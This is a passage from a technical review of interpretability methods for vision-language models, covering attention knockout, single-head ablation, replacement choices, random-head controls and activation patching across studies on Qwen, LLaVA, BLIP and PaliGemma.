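Visual information mainly enters through the answer options. On the spatial pairs, Qwen scored 67% with the video and 54% without it, so the video added about 13 points. Blocking the instruction and both options from attending to the video removed nearly 12 of those points, even though the answer's tokens could still attend to it. Blocking the answer's tokens from attending to the video had almost no effect. This again fits the idea that the text-mediated pathway matters most when the prompt contains the possible answers.

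Within the options, blocking the nouns usually had one of the largest effects. Verbs mattered more in a third set of pairs, about the order of events, but the scores on that set are hard to interpret because both models scored below chance, at 43% and 44%, yet reached 77% and 73% when asked to answer with just "A" or "B". Some wordings seem to have made a sentence more or less probable whatever the video showed. For example, on pairs that tested the word "while", the models preferred the correct sentence only 13% and 17% of the time.

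Video models also have to combine information from different frames. Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, blocked attention between frames in the first half of a LLaVA-NeXT model that they had trained further on video. On questions the model had answered correctly, accuracy fell by between 18% (on changes of scene) and 61% (on counting moving objects). These drops aren't directly comparable, because guessing would lower accuracy by 50% on the scene questions, which have two options, and by 75% on the counting questions, which have four. Blocking these links in a moving window had little effect on the version of the model without video training.

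Kim and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping only the routes that their knockouts had identified as important. The model performed about as well as before with 58% of its attention links blocked, so the remaining routes are enough for these tasks. Blocking routes one at a time could not have shown this.

### How many layers to block

Blocking attention in a single layer often has little effect, because the reading tokens may already hold the information in their residual streams or may pick it up in the next layer. Kim and colleagues noticed this with narrow windows and chose a window of nine layers. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) compared six window widths in models that process sound and video. Windows of one or three layers gave small, noisy drops. A window of 11 gave large drops but spread them over so many layers that the end of each stage was no longer visible.

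That work chose a window of seven layers, partly because its models differ in depth. A nine-layer window covers a quarter of a 36-layer model but almost a third of a 28-layer one, so the same width blocks attention in a larger share of the shallower model. Zhang and colleagues tried widths from one to 15 layers. They found both visual stages at every width, but wider windows made the drops larger and gradually merged them into one. The 60% and 21% figures come from nine-layer windows and would be different with other widths.

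Blocking attention between two groups of tokens in every layer can still leave an indirect route between them. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes this for a block between the answer token and the question. The answer token can still attend to the punctuation and formatting tokens between them, which can attend to the question. The measured effect is therefore only what the direct link adds to the information that arrives indirectly. The same applies to a block between the final token and the image.

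### Testing only questions that the model gets right

Geva et al., Zhang et al. and Kim et al. all restricted their knockouts to questions that the model had answered correctly. This makes sense for tracing how a model reaches the right answer, and it removes many errors and some guesses. But accuracy on these questions starts at 100%, so a knockout cannot raise it.

When Testa and colleagues blocked the instruction from the video, Qwen changed its choice on 8.19% of the 1,600 spatial pairs, while accuracy rose by 0.06 points. About 65 correct choices became wrong and 66 wrong ones became correct. The block therefore appears to have no effect on accuracy over the full set, but the measured loss would be about 6% if only the pairs that Qwen originally got right were counted.

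Testing only on examples that a model already answers correctly can also hide improvements. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, blocking attention to the image while the models wrote "The fruit in the image is" raised accuracy by up to 6 points. This gain could not have appeared on a set of fruits the models already named correctly, because accuracy would have started at 100%.

It also changes which kinds of question researchers study. Zhang and colleagues mostly chose types on which LLaVA-1.5-13B scored above 80%. They excluded open questions about an object's category, where the model scored only 63%, and about relations, where it scored 53%. These types are probably the closest in GQA to Neo and colleagues' "What is on the bed?", so excluding them may have contributed to the conflict between the two studies.

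### Blocking the image partway through an answer

A model that writes out its reasoning produces many tokens before answering, and each of them can attend to the image. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues studied how long the model needs this access in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026). They mainly used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, and didn't filter the questions by whether the model got them right.

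They could block the image while the model processed the question, while it wrote the answer, or both. What earlier tokens had already taken in stayed available. Their measure is the knockout loss:

$$\Delta_{\text{KO}}=A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{KO}}$$

Here $A_{\text{KO}}$ is the accuracy with the image blocked during the answer, and $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy without that block. The question's tokens have the same access to the image in both runs, so the loss measures only the added effect of blocking the image during the answer.

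One task was to count the objects of a given colour among six or seven coloured shapes, and another used counting questions about photographs from the TallyQA benchmark. When the model gave only the final answer, blocking attention to the image after the model had processed the question caused no observed loss of accuracy on either task. Blocking attention to the question's tokens lowered accuracy if the block began before about layer 44 for the shapes or layer 24 for the photographs. These direct answers therefore depended on information gathered in the question's tokens, as in most of Zhang and colleagues' results.

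The results differed when Osaka and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step, in at most 120 words, before answering. Blocking the image from the start of the response lowered accuracy on 50 pictures of shapes by 24 points in one computing setup and 28 in another. When the block began after 32 tokens, the loss was still about two thirds of the loss when it began after one token. When it began after 64 tokens, the loss was small. On the photographs, the loss had faded by 32 tokens. Reasoning did not improve accuracy on the photographs even without a block, and with the block the model did worse when it reasoned than when it answered directly.

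Osaka and colleagues tested whether the instruction to reason itself made the model more dependent on the image. They kept the instruction but started the response with "Answer:", so the model had to answer at once. The loss disappeared, so the instruction alone did not cause it. But blocking attention can also disrupt more steps in a longer answer, so the result doesn't show that reasoning as such requires the image.

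### When the model has written down what it needs

Osaka and colleagues suspected that the model needs the image only until the necessary facts are available as text. They tested this by supplying descriptions of the shapes. With a full description, which gave every object's colour but not the count, knockout did not change accuracy. Knockout still lowered accuracy when the description omitted the colours or was replaced with unrelated text of the same length.

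A second experiment used pairs of questions. The first question was which quarter of the picture contained, say, the only red triangle, and the second was how many blue objects were in that quarter. The answer to the first question was always correct. When it gave only the quarter, without the other objects' colours, the model lost accuracy on the second question under knockout. When it also listed "a blue square, a red triangle, and a red square", the drop in accuracy was close to zero. A list of equal length that gave only the shapes did not help.

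They then looked at colours the model itself wrote down. For each response, they started the block either just before the model named the first colour it needed or just after it had written enough to determine the count.

| Could the question's tokens attend to the image? | Loss before the colours (points) | Loss after the colours (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| No | 29.0 | 1.4 |

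Not every response reached the second stage, but the difference remained among the pictures whose responses did. The model has also written more by the second stage, and its answer may already be fixed, so the comparison doesn't prove that writing the colours down removed the need for the image.

Blocking could have caused the early loss by disrupting the model rather than by withholding information. To test this, the researchers left the links open and replaced the image tokens' stored keys and values with those from a recoloured picture that had a different correct count. This moved the model's answers towards the other picture's count if done before the model had written the colours, but had no observed effect if done afterwards. Using a picture with an object recoloured in another quarter, which left the correct count the same, lowered the score by only 1.2 points, so replacing the image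 states did not disrupt the model much in general.

The image information that the question's tokens have taken in still matters when the visible text is the same. Osaka and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of a response and had the model process them again, either with or without letting the question's tokens attend to the image. In both cases, they then blocked the image for the rest of the answer.

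| First 64 tokens came from a run where the question's tokens | Image access for the question when repeated | Accuracy before → after the block (%) | Loss (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attend to the image | Yes | 87 → 81 | 6 (2 to 11) |
| Could attend to the image | No | 80 → 66 | 14 (8 to 21) |
| Could not attend to the image | Yes | 83 → 67 | 16 (8 to 25) |
| Could not attend to the image | No | 69 → 33 | 36 (26 to 46) |

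For both sets of opening tokens, the loss was larger when the question's tokens could not attend to the image. The text-mediated pathway had therefore carried information that the visible words did not. The 36-point loss may be an underestimate because of a floor effect. The correct answers were split almost equally among zero, one and two, so a model that always gave the same answer would also score about 33%.

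A second model, InternVL3-14B, also lost accuracy under knockout when it reasoned step by step but not when it answered directly. A list of the colours in the earlier answer protected its accuracy too. But blocking the question's tokens made it lose more accuracy only when the image was also blocked from the start of the answer. Osaka and colleagues ran the tests before and after the colours only on Qwen.

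The sample sizes also limit how much a loss of zero can rule out. If a block changes none of $n$ independent answers, the upper end of the 95% interval for the true rate of change is

$$1-0.025^{1/n}$$

This is 3.6% for 100 pictures and 7.1% for 50. A drop of a few points could therefore go unnoticed in these experiments, even where the measured loss is exactly zero.

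## Removing single attention heads

The knockouts described so far mostly blocked a link in all heads of a layer at once. They can show that the final token depends on image information around layer 15, but not which heads carry it. Head ablation tests heads one at a time or in chosen groups.

### Where to cut

Let $z_i^h$ be the weighted sum of value vectors that head $h$ computes at position $i$. The layer places these vectors side by side for all $H$ heads and multiplies the result by one large matrix, the output projection $W_O$. This is equivalent to adding up separate outputs, each computed with one head's block of that matrix:

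$$a_i=\sum_{h=1}^{H} z_i^h W_O^h$$

To remove one head, a researcher has to replace $z_i^h$ before this multiplication, because afterward every number in $a_i$ is a mixture of all the heads.

Suppose a layer has two heads whose outputs are the single numbers 2 and 1, and their blocks of $W_O$ are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The layer's output is (3, 1). Removing the first head would change it to (1, −1), and removing only the second would change it to (2, 2). Setting the first number of the layer's output to zero gives (0, 1), which matches neither result.

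Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code. It is easy to make because the output of the whole attention block is the obvious place to intervene. Huang compared the faulty and correct methods on GPT-2 small, a text-only language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The two methods' estimates of the 144 heads' effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The result was the same for DistilGPT2, a smaller model. LLaVA-type models combine their heads in the same way, so the mistake would be just as serious there. A simple test for the mistake is to check that the intervention changes only the chosen head's part of the projection's input.

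### What to put in the head's place

After isolating the head, the experimenter has to replace its output with something else. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. The first is deletion, which removes information about the input that later layers would have used, and only this effect shows what the head contributed. The second is spoofing, which inserts information that is false or inconsistent with what the other components provide.

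A small example shows how much the choice of replacement for a head's output matters. Suppose a network adds two heads' outputs to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, and both positions are equally common.

| | Object on the left | Object on the right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Head B | −4 | 4 | 0 |

The average squared change in the sum is then:

| Replacement | Ablating head A | Ablating head B |
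|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 16 |
| Mean | 1 | 16 |
| Output on a random picture | 2 | 32 |

In this example, replacing the heads' outputs with zeros makes head A look six times as important as head B, while replacing them with their means makes head B look 16 times as important as head A. For a head whose output has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$ with zeros, $\sigma^2$ with the mean, and $2\sigma^2$ with the head's output on a random picture. The large constant part of head A's output carries no information about the picture, but later layers were trained with it present, and zeroing the head removes it. The mean is therefore better for finding which head carries information about position.

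The mean also has a weakness, because it may be a vector that the head never produces. An output from another example is always realistic, but it can carry the wrong answer, which is why using one lowers performance twice as much here. Counterfactual ablation reduces that problem by taking the output from a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names, but researchers have to design those inputs for every task.

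Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, searches for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\,M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. The search for the best constant starts from the mean and improves it step by step. In the example above, the search would stay at the mean, but in a real network the best constant can be quite different. Any other replacement that ignores the input amounts to picking a constant, perhaps at random, so on average it can't do less damage than the best constant. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra damage to spoofing.

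The methods were compared on GPT-2 small by ablating attention heads and feed-forward layers one by one. The prompts were unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John".

| Replacement | Optimal effect as a share of this effect (median, %) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1 | 0.590 |
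| Mean | 33.0 | 0.825 |
| Output on another example | 17.7 | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100 | 0.907 |

They argue that spoofing caused nearly nine tenths of the effect of zeroing a typical component. Zeroing also produced the ranking that least resembled the one from counterfactual ablation. Using the optimal constant instead requires a separate search for every component and task.

Zeroing can mislead just as badly in image models. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, studied register tokens, which are extra tokens that stand for no part of the picture. When they zeroed the four registers of an image model called DINOv3, classification accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.4%. When they instead replaced the registers with averages, matched noise or registers from other images, accuracy stayed between 62.0% and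 62.1%. The model needs plausible values in those positions, but for this task it doesn't need the registers' information about the particular image. Replacing a token with an average can still reveal a real dependence. Doing so to the token that summarises the image cut accuracy to 0.1%, as zeroing did. The study tested tokens rather than heads, but the same objection applies to zeroing heads.

### Three heads in BLIP

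BLIP is a vision-language model whose text encoder attends to the image through separate cross-attention layers. Each head in those layers brings information only from image to text, so its effect is easier to interpret than that of a head in LLaVA.

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) looked for cross-attention heads that matter in many tasks. Their method, NOTICE, uses activation patching rather than removing heads. They change the input so that the model no longer gives the original answer, then restore one head's output from the original run and measure how far the model's scores move back towards the right answer. This is closer to a test of whether the head's output is sufficient to recover the answer than of whether it is necessary.

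To change the image, they used pairs of photographs that differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. To change the text, they swapped both answer options for options from another question. The questions came from three datasets, about subjects, verbs and objects, about the states of objects ("modern" or "ancient"), and about facial expressions. They called a head universal if its effect was two standard deviations above the average in every task. Three of BLIP's heads qualified:

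| Head | Stands out when this changes | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | Image or text | Object detection: attends to the patches showing the named object |
| Layer 5, head 3 | Image | Object suppression: attends away from those patches |
| Layer 0, head 11 | Text | Outlier suppression: moves attention away from uninformative patches that usually get very high weights |

The evidence that these heads matter is stronger than the evidence for what they do, because Golovanevsky and colleagues assigned the functions only by looking at attention maps. Layer 5, head 3 even changed function with the task, suppressing outliers instead of objects when the pictures showed faces.

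The study used no random or layer-matched control heads, although its rule does compare each head with all the others. That rule would pick out some heads in almost any model. BLIP has 144 cross-attention heads, and if their effects followed a bell curve, about three would lie more than two standard deviations above the average in any one task. The same heads would be much less likely to do so in three tasks by chance. The results also cover only questions that BLIP answered correctly, and it answered 16.1% correctly on the subject–verb–object dataset.

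In LLaVA-1.5-7B, seven heads stood out under both kinds of change, and all seven suppressed outliers. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that cross-attention heads in BLIP link words to image regions and that self-attention heads in LLaVA do not. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because the published analysis of functions covers only those seven LLaVA heads. Another twelve stood out only when the image changed, which makes them more likely candidates for locating objects.

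### Sets of heads in larger models

Current models have a thousand heads or more, and may divide the work so finely that no single head matters much. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from *Map the Flow*, tested this on ten models from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen families. The researchers asked each model to name the main object in a photograph and kept 200 photographs for which it answered correctly.

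To cut a head off from the image without disturbing its processing of text, the researchers replaced only the image tokens' keys and values, using averages from 100 other images. This also avoids most of the shift of attention to the text that ordinary knockout causes. They measured the answer's score before the softmax, scaled so that the intact model scores one and the model with every head cut off from the image scores zero.

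In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 1,024 heads, no single head accounted for more than 5% of that range in 80% of cases. The researchers therefore cut off random groups instead, each containing 75% of the heads, and repeated this 10,000 times for every image. They then fitted a linear model:

$$\hat\pi(x)=b+\sum_{n}\theta_n x_n$$

where $x_n$ is one if head $n$ can still take in the image and zero if it can't. The coefficient $\theta_n$ estimates how much the head contributes. On groups left out of the fitting, this simple sum explained between 77% and 92% of the variation in the answer's score, depending on the model.

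The coefficients did not correlate significantly with how much a head attends to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in the early layers attend strongly to the image but contribute little to the answer. The important heads are mostly in the middle and later layers, and the models rely on similar sets of them for photographs of similar objects. Rewording the question hardly changed the pattern.

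To check the ranking, Kim and colleagues counted how many heads they had to leave connected to recover 80% of the answer's score. Their method needed fewer heads than a ranking by attention, a ranking by single-head ablation or a random choice. The random heads came from the whole network, so part of the advantage over them may come from choosing the right layers. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would show how much. The coefficients also describe a model that has already lost most of its access to the image, and a head may contribute less when all the others are working.

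The same study also bears on which route visual information takes. When the researchers kept only the important heads and let only the final token and the tokens of the word "ASSISTANT" just before it attend to the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B retained 98% of the remaining score, even though the words of the question had no access to the image. This agrees with the strong direct effects that Neo and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues found when a model had to name an object the question doesn't mention.

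### Vision heads in PaliGemma

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, ranked the heads of PaliGemma-3B by their average attention to the image, a property that Kim and colleagues found uninformative. They suppressed the top 5, 10 and 20 heads and used another model to judge whether PaliGemma's captions and answers were accurate.

| Heads suppressed | Accurate captions (%) | Accurate answers to questions (%) |
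|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 68 |
| 5 | 81 | 72 |
| 10 | 78 | 72 |
| 20 | 66 | 68 |

Captions got steadily worse, but answers to questions did not. Shanbhag and colleagues describe the results as causal evidence that removing these heads makes the model's outputs less accurate, but the table supports this claim only for captions.

The paper's experiments generally used 100 to 200 images. If this one did too, the standard error of the difference between two caption scores is roughly 4 to 6 points. The losses of 2 and 5 points could then easily be noise, as could the 4-point gain on questions. The 17-point loss with 20 heads is probably real. The group sizes are also in some doubt, because the paper lists 5, 20 and 50 heads in its methods but reports scores for 5, 10 and 20.

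The larger problem is that the study reports no control heads. PaliGemma-3B has 18 layers of eight heads, so 20 heads are about 14% of the total. Removing any 20 heads might harm captions, so without a random set for comparison, the 17 points can't be attributed to these heads' attention to the image.

### Random heads as a control

A control set should contain as many heads as the set under test, taken from the same layers, because the harm from an ablation depends on its depth. It also takes many such sets. If $b$ of $R$ random sets have an effect at least as large as the chosen set, the probability of such a result by chance is about

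$$p=\frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With a single random set, $p$ can't fall below 0.5, however large the difference. Twenty sets allow 0.048, just under the usual 5% level.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied this to Qwen3-VL-8B. They found heads by measuring attention to the image region a question was about. They did this in 12 versions, which differed in the kind of question, the images and the tokens whose attention they measured. For each version, they took the top 100 heads, blocked those heads' attention to the image, and asked the model which of four things a photograph showed. They measured how much the right answer's probability fell and subtracted the fall on an unrelated photograph.

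The results depended most on which tokens' attention was used to choose the heads. Sets chosen by the attention of the question's own words did more damage than all 20 of their layer-matched random sets, but sets chosen by the attention of the prompt's last token did not. In the two strongest cases, the question asked the model to find a named object, and blocking the heads lowered the probability by 0.12 and 0.13. None of the 250 layer-matched random sets did as much damage, and their average effect was close to zero. The result held when the random heads were matched by how much they attend to the image, so the damage doesn't come merely from blocking heads that attend to it strongly. Even blocking 200 or 400 random heads had an effect of at most 0.025.

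A second test shows how comparing against only one random set can mislead. Kadir and Sonntag forced the heads to attend to one picture in a grid of four and measured how far this moved the answer. The 12 chosen sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while individual layer-matched random sets scored between −0.34 and 0.84. None of the 12 beat its random sets by more than chance would allow, but a researcher who drew only one random set could have concluded that the chosen heads were far better or far worse than random.

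Other studies also commonly use random heads as a control. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) scaled the output of selected heads to nearly zero. Suppressing the 10% of heads most closely linked to a function caused a large drop in performance, while suppressing the same number of random heads caused a small one.

Heads linked to another task make a stricter control. In *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025), zeroing the "reasoning heads" of a small text-only model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest from 30.0% to 26.6%, while zeroing heads linked to trivia questions lowered it to 0%. In a larger model, the score rose from 40.0% to 53.3% with the reasoning heads zeroed and to 50.0% with the trivia heads zeroed. The contest has only 30 problems, so these gains are three or four problems, but they don't support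 the idea that the larger model needed its reasoning heads for this contest.

### Checking the result on new examples

Some heads will have large effects by chance in any sample, so choosing the heads with the largest effects partly selects for chance. Huang's audit of GPT-2 small guarded against this by choosing the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples and measuring their effects again on another 100. The task was to continue a repeated list of four words, so that after "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3" the model should produce "w4".

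The measure was the log probability of the correct answer. Accuracy was 99.5% on this task and 0% on adding two numbers, the comparison task.

| Heads | Average loss in log-probability on new examples | Middle 90% of control sets |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | |
| Random sets of five | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched sets of five | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A loss of 0.412 means that removing a typical head from the chosen five cut the right answer's probability by about a third. None of the 1,000 random sets or 1,000 layer-matched sets reached this loss. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

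The audit did not establish that the five heads are specialised for copying. Removing them hurt copying more than addition, but the difference was only suggestive (p = 0.078), and it weakened in a larger run (p = 0.274). Four of the five are in the first two layers. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a wide range of tasks depends on certain heads in the same part of other text-only models. Zeroing one such head in Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in programming and 38 on general benchmarks, and often made the model repeat itself. A head like this would also look essential for captioning, even if it had nothing to do with images.

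GPT-2 has no image input, so its heads and effect sizes are not evidence about vision-language models. The same checks still apply: intervening before the output projection, using a measure that can still rise or fall, testing the chosen heads on new examples, and comparing them with heads from the same layers. In a LLaVA-type model, a test of cross-modal attention must also keep the head's processing of text unchanged, as the methods of Kim and colleagues and of Kadir and Sonntag do. Huang replaced the heads with zeros and names this as a limitation, since part of the measured effect may be spoofing.

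### Why the effects of single heads do not add up

Kadem and Zheng report that when Michel and colleagues removed BERT's heads one at a time, most of the removals made little difference. This doesn't mean that a model could lose all those heads at once. A small effect can have two causes, which have different consequences.

If many heads each supply a small part of the answer's score, the effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' effects. For example, a hundred heads could produce the whole score even though each contributes only 1% and looks unimportant when removed alone. If several heads supply the same information, each can look useless when removed alone, and removing them all has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Self-repair in later layers can have the same result.

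Kim and colleagues' results contain evidence of both. Their linear model fits well, so much of the contribution does add up. But suppose it added up perfectly. Any group of heads that supplied 80% of the answer's score on its own would then leave exactly 20% when removed:

$$\pi(\text{group alone})+\pi(\text{all other heads})=1$$

The researchers had to remove many more heads to bring the score below 20% than they had to keep to hold it above 80%. If the heads' contributions simply added up, the same number would be enough for both tests. Instead, when a group that can hold the score above 80% by itself is removed, the remaining heads still keep it above 20%, so they duplicate part of that group's work. The gap was wider in larger models, so single-head ablation may become less informative as models grow.

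The effects of removing heads separately can also add up to more than the effect of removing them together. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing either of two heads in the same early layer lowers the mathematics score by about 81 points. Removing both can't lower it by 162, so the two effects must overlap at least partly.

Bair and colleagues compared two ways of choosing five heads to remove from that model. In the first, they tested each of the 1,024 heads separately and removed the five with the largest effects. In the second, they removed the most important head, retested all the remaining ones, and repeated this until five were gone.

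| Capability | Loss with five heads ranked separately (points) | Loss with retesting after each removal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Programming | 17.0 | 20.0 |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 |

Retesting found a more damaging set of heads than the separate ranking every time. Backup heads would explain this, because removing a backup does damage only once the head it duplicates is gone. It could also happen if the heads ranked highest separately cause overlapping damage.

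Retesting took 5,120 evaluations, and trying every possible pair of heads would take more than 500,000. Removing random groups and fitting a linear model, much as Kim and colleagues did, takes far fewer. With 200 evaluations, Bair and colleagues found five heads whose removal lowered the score on swearing by 85.4 points, almost as much as with retesting. On rhyming, the same approach did worse than the separate ranking, and removing the heads it found with 100 evaluations lowered the score by 34.5 points.

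## Why a harmless ablation does not show that a component is unused

When an ablation leaves a model's answers unchanged, the model may not use the removed component, or may have a second source for the same information. Salazar and colleagues tried to separate these cases with three tests on the same models and questions: activation patching between pairs of pictures, attention knockout, and patching into a run whose image is pure noise. For object recognition, the answers followed the direct pathway, but blocking it did no harm.

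### Three tasks and two kinds of picture

The tasks were recognition ("What is the shape of the object in the image?"), localisation ("Where is the star in the image?") and spatial relations ("Where is the star in relation to the circle?"). Each task had 400 synthetic pictures of coloured shapes on a white background. For recognition and localisation, one shape appeared above, below, left or right of the centre. For spatial relations, there was also a second shape at the centre.

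The natural pictures came with 146 recognition questions, 1,846 questions about relations and 3,407 about localisation. The recognition questions came from Neo and colleagues' set, and most asked what a person was holding. Salazar and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-4B as their main model. They repeated the patching and knockout tests on InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and some of the patching on larger Qwen models.

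They used a "choices" prompt, which listed the possible answers, and an "open" prompt, which asked only for a single word. For open prompts, they took the highest-scoring word among the valid answers, even if the model would have written something else. The results below are for open prompts unless stated otherwise.

For patching, they paired pictures for which the same question has different answers. In the synthetic recognition pairs, only the shape differed. For natural relations and localisation, the second picture was a mirror image of the first, so left and right were swapped. They kept only pairs where the model answered both questions correctly. They then ran the model on one picture and replaced the states of all the question tokens, in every layer, with those from its run on the other picture. The image tokens and question tokens then carried conflicting information, and the answer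 showed which the model followed.

### Recognition uses a pathway that it does not need

| Test on Qwen3-VL-4B | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Question's states taken from the other picture: answers that still follow the image tokens | 100% | 96.7% |
| Final token blocked from the image: change in accuracy | 0.0 points | +1.4 points |
| Question blocked from the image: change in accuracy | 0.0 points | −2.7 points |
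| Image replaced with noise, question's states taken from the real picture: accuracy | 100% | 81.9% |

In the first test, the model almost always ignored the visual information in the question's tokens. Patching one layer at a time gave the same result, since replacing the question's states had no effect at any layer, while replacing the image tokens' states changed the answer even in late layers. Salazar and colleagues conclude that recognition normally uses the direct pathway.

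The noise test shows why the model can do without this pathway. The question's tokens also contained the object's identity, so the final token could get it from them when the image had no useful information. The knockout alone would have suggested that the pathway plays no part in recognition. Without any image information, the model scores only 24.5% on the synthetic pictures and 9.6% on the natural ones.

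The natural samples are small. The 96.7% is 59 of 61 pairs, and the 1.4-point gain amounts to two photographs. A plain black or white image gave 91.7%, so the 81.9% may be slightly low because noise disturbs the model in other ways.

### The route changes with the task, the picture and the prompt

| Task and pictures | Answers that follow the question's states (%) | Final token blocked from image (points) | Question blocked from image (points) | Final token blocked from question (points) |
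|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations, synthetic | 98.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations, natural | 91.4 | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localisation, synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation, natural | 89.9 | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Information about spatial relations travels mainly through the text-mediated pathway. Layer-by-layer patching shows it moving from the image tokens to the question's tokens in the middle of the network, and then to the final token. Once the information has reached the question's tokens, replacing the image tokens' states no longer changes the answer.

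Blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy the most on these tasks. On natural relations, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 50.2%. The model scores 26.4% without an image, so the block removed about 59% of the accuracy the image added. On natural localisation, the same calculation gives 55%.

A small knockout effect can also mislead about the text-mediated pathway. On the synthetic relations, 98% of answers followed the question's states, but blocking the question's attention to the image removed only 10.5 of the 75 points that the image contributed. The model must have obtained most of the information by another route, so the text-mediated pathway is not the only pathway with a backup.

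The average for natural relations also combines datasets with different results. Blocking the final token from attending to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on one set of computer-generated scenes. It did not change accuracy on another set and slightly raised it on the other three, so the average change was −1.5 points.

The route that location information takes through a model can depend on the type of picture. Qwen's answers followed the image tokens in all 200 synthetic pairs, but followed the question's states in about 90% of the natural pairs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that this is because a photograph contains other objects, so the model may first have to find the one in the question. But the two sets of pairs differ in more than clutter, because the natural pairs mirror the entire scene while the synthetic pairs move only one shape. Adding distracting shapes to the synthetic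 pictures would be a cleaner test. In LLaVA, the information passed through the question text for both kinds of picture.

The prompt mattered for recognition. When the prompt listed the possible answers, replacing the question's states in the middle layers often switched the answer to the other picture's object. Listing the answers hardly changed accuracy, so the shift doesn't reflect a harder task. Neither listing the answers nor rewording the question changed the main route for the other two tasks. Across four wordings of the synthetic relations question, 86.5% to 98% of answers followed the question's states.

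### Why the knockout studies disagreed

These results support the idea that much of the disagreement between Zhang and colleagues' findings and those of Neo and colleagues comes from their different tasks. In Salazar and colleagues' tests, listing possible answers and asking about spatial relations, both of which Zhang and colleagues did, favoured the text-mediated pathway, while open questions about an object's identity, like those Neo and colleagues asked, favoured the direct one.

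Salazar and colleagues propose a similar explanation for the results of two patching studies. One used questions about where an object was relative to another and found that text tokens carried the answer. The other, by Cui and colleagues, used questions about the colour of a square next to another square and found that the final token could take the colour from the image. The second type of question mentions a spatial relation, but its answer is an attribute of an object.

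This explanation does not account for one result. In Neo and colleagues' experiment, blocking the final token from attending to an object and its surroundings in every layer reduced LLaVA's performance by a third, yet blocking it from the whole image did not harm Qwen on questions from the same set. LLaVA may have a weaker backup, although the same block lowered its score by only 0.5 points on synthetic recognition. The scoring may also explain part of the difference. Salazar and colleagues took the highest-scoring of 22 object names as the model's answer, so the correct name could lose some of its score and still be chosen. They report no knockout of LLaVA on the natural recognition questions, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

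A model can use a pathway it doesn't need, which also matters when interpreting later knockouts. Osaka and colleagues found that blocking attention to the image after the question did not reduce Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy when it answered directly. This shows that the question's tokens held enough information for the answer, but in an ordinary run the model could still have been taking some of that information from the image.

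### What the patching results leave open

Salazar and colleagues neither patched nor blocked the special tokens, which mark where the image, the question and each turn of the conversation begin and end. Some of these tokens lie between the question and the final token and can relay information from the image. "Direct" in these experiments therefore means only that the information did not pass through the words of the question. Salazar and colleagues acknowledge that this route could also explain why blocking the final token from the question lowered performance so little in Qwen. In LLaVA, the same block lowered performance on synthetic localisation by 47.2 points.

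In the patching test, LLaVA recognised objects through the direct pathway, as Qwen did. But blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered LLaVA's accuracy on synthetic recognition from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score without an image. The direct pathway was open throughout but apparently was not enough for the task on its own, so the result doesn't fit the simple account of a main route and a backup.

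Patching between two pictures may have missed information that the pictures share. For instance, the question's tokens may encode that there is a single shape to name, and LLaVA may need this before it takes the shape's identity from the image. Swapping those tokens between two such pictures would change nothing, but blocking their attention to the image would remove this information. The block could also have disrupted the model in other ways. Kaduri and colleagues saw InternVL2 refuse to describe an image after a similar knockout.

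*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises a more general objection to treating patching as a test of use. It argues that patching identifies a set of states sufficient to change a model's behaviour, but does not establish that the set is necessary or unique. Salazar and colleagues' design partly answers this objection because the two sources conflict, so the test shows which one prevails. However, the other source may still contribute to the answer.

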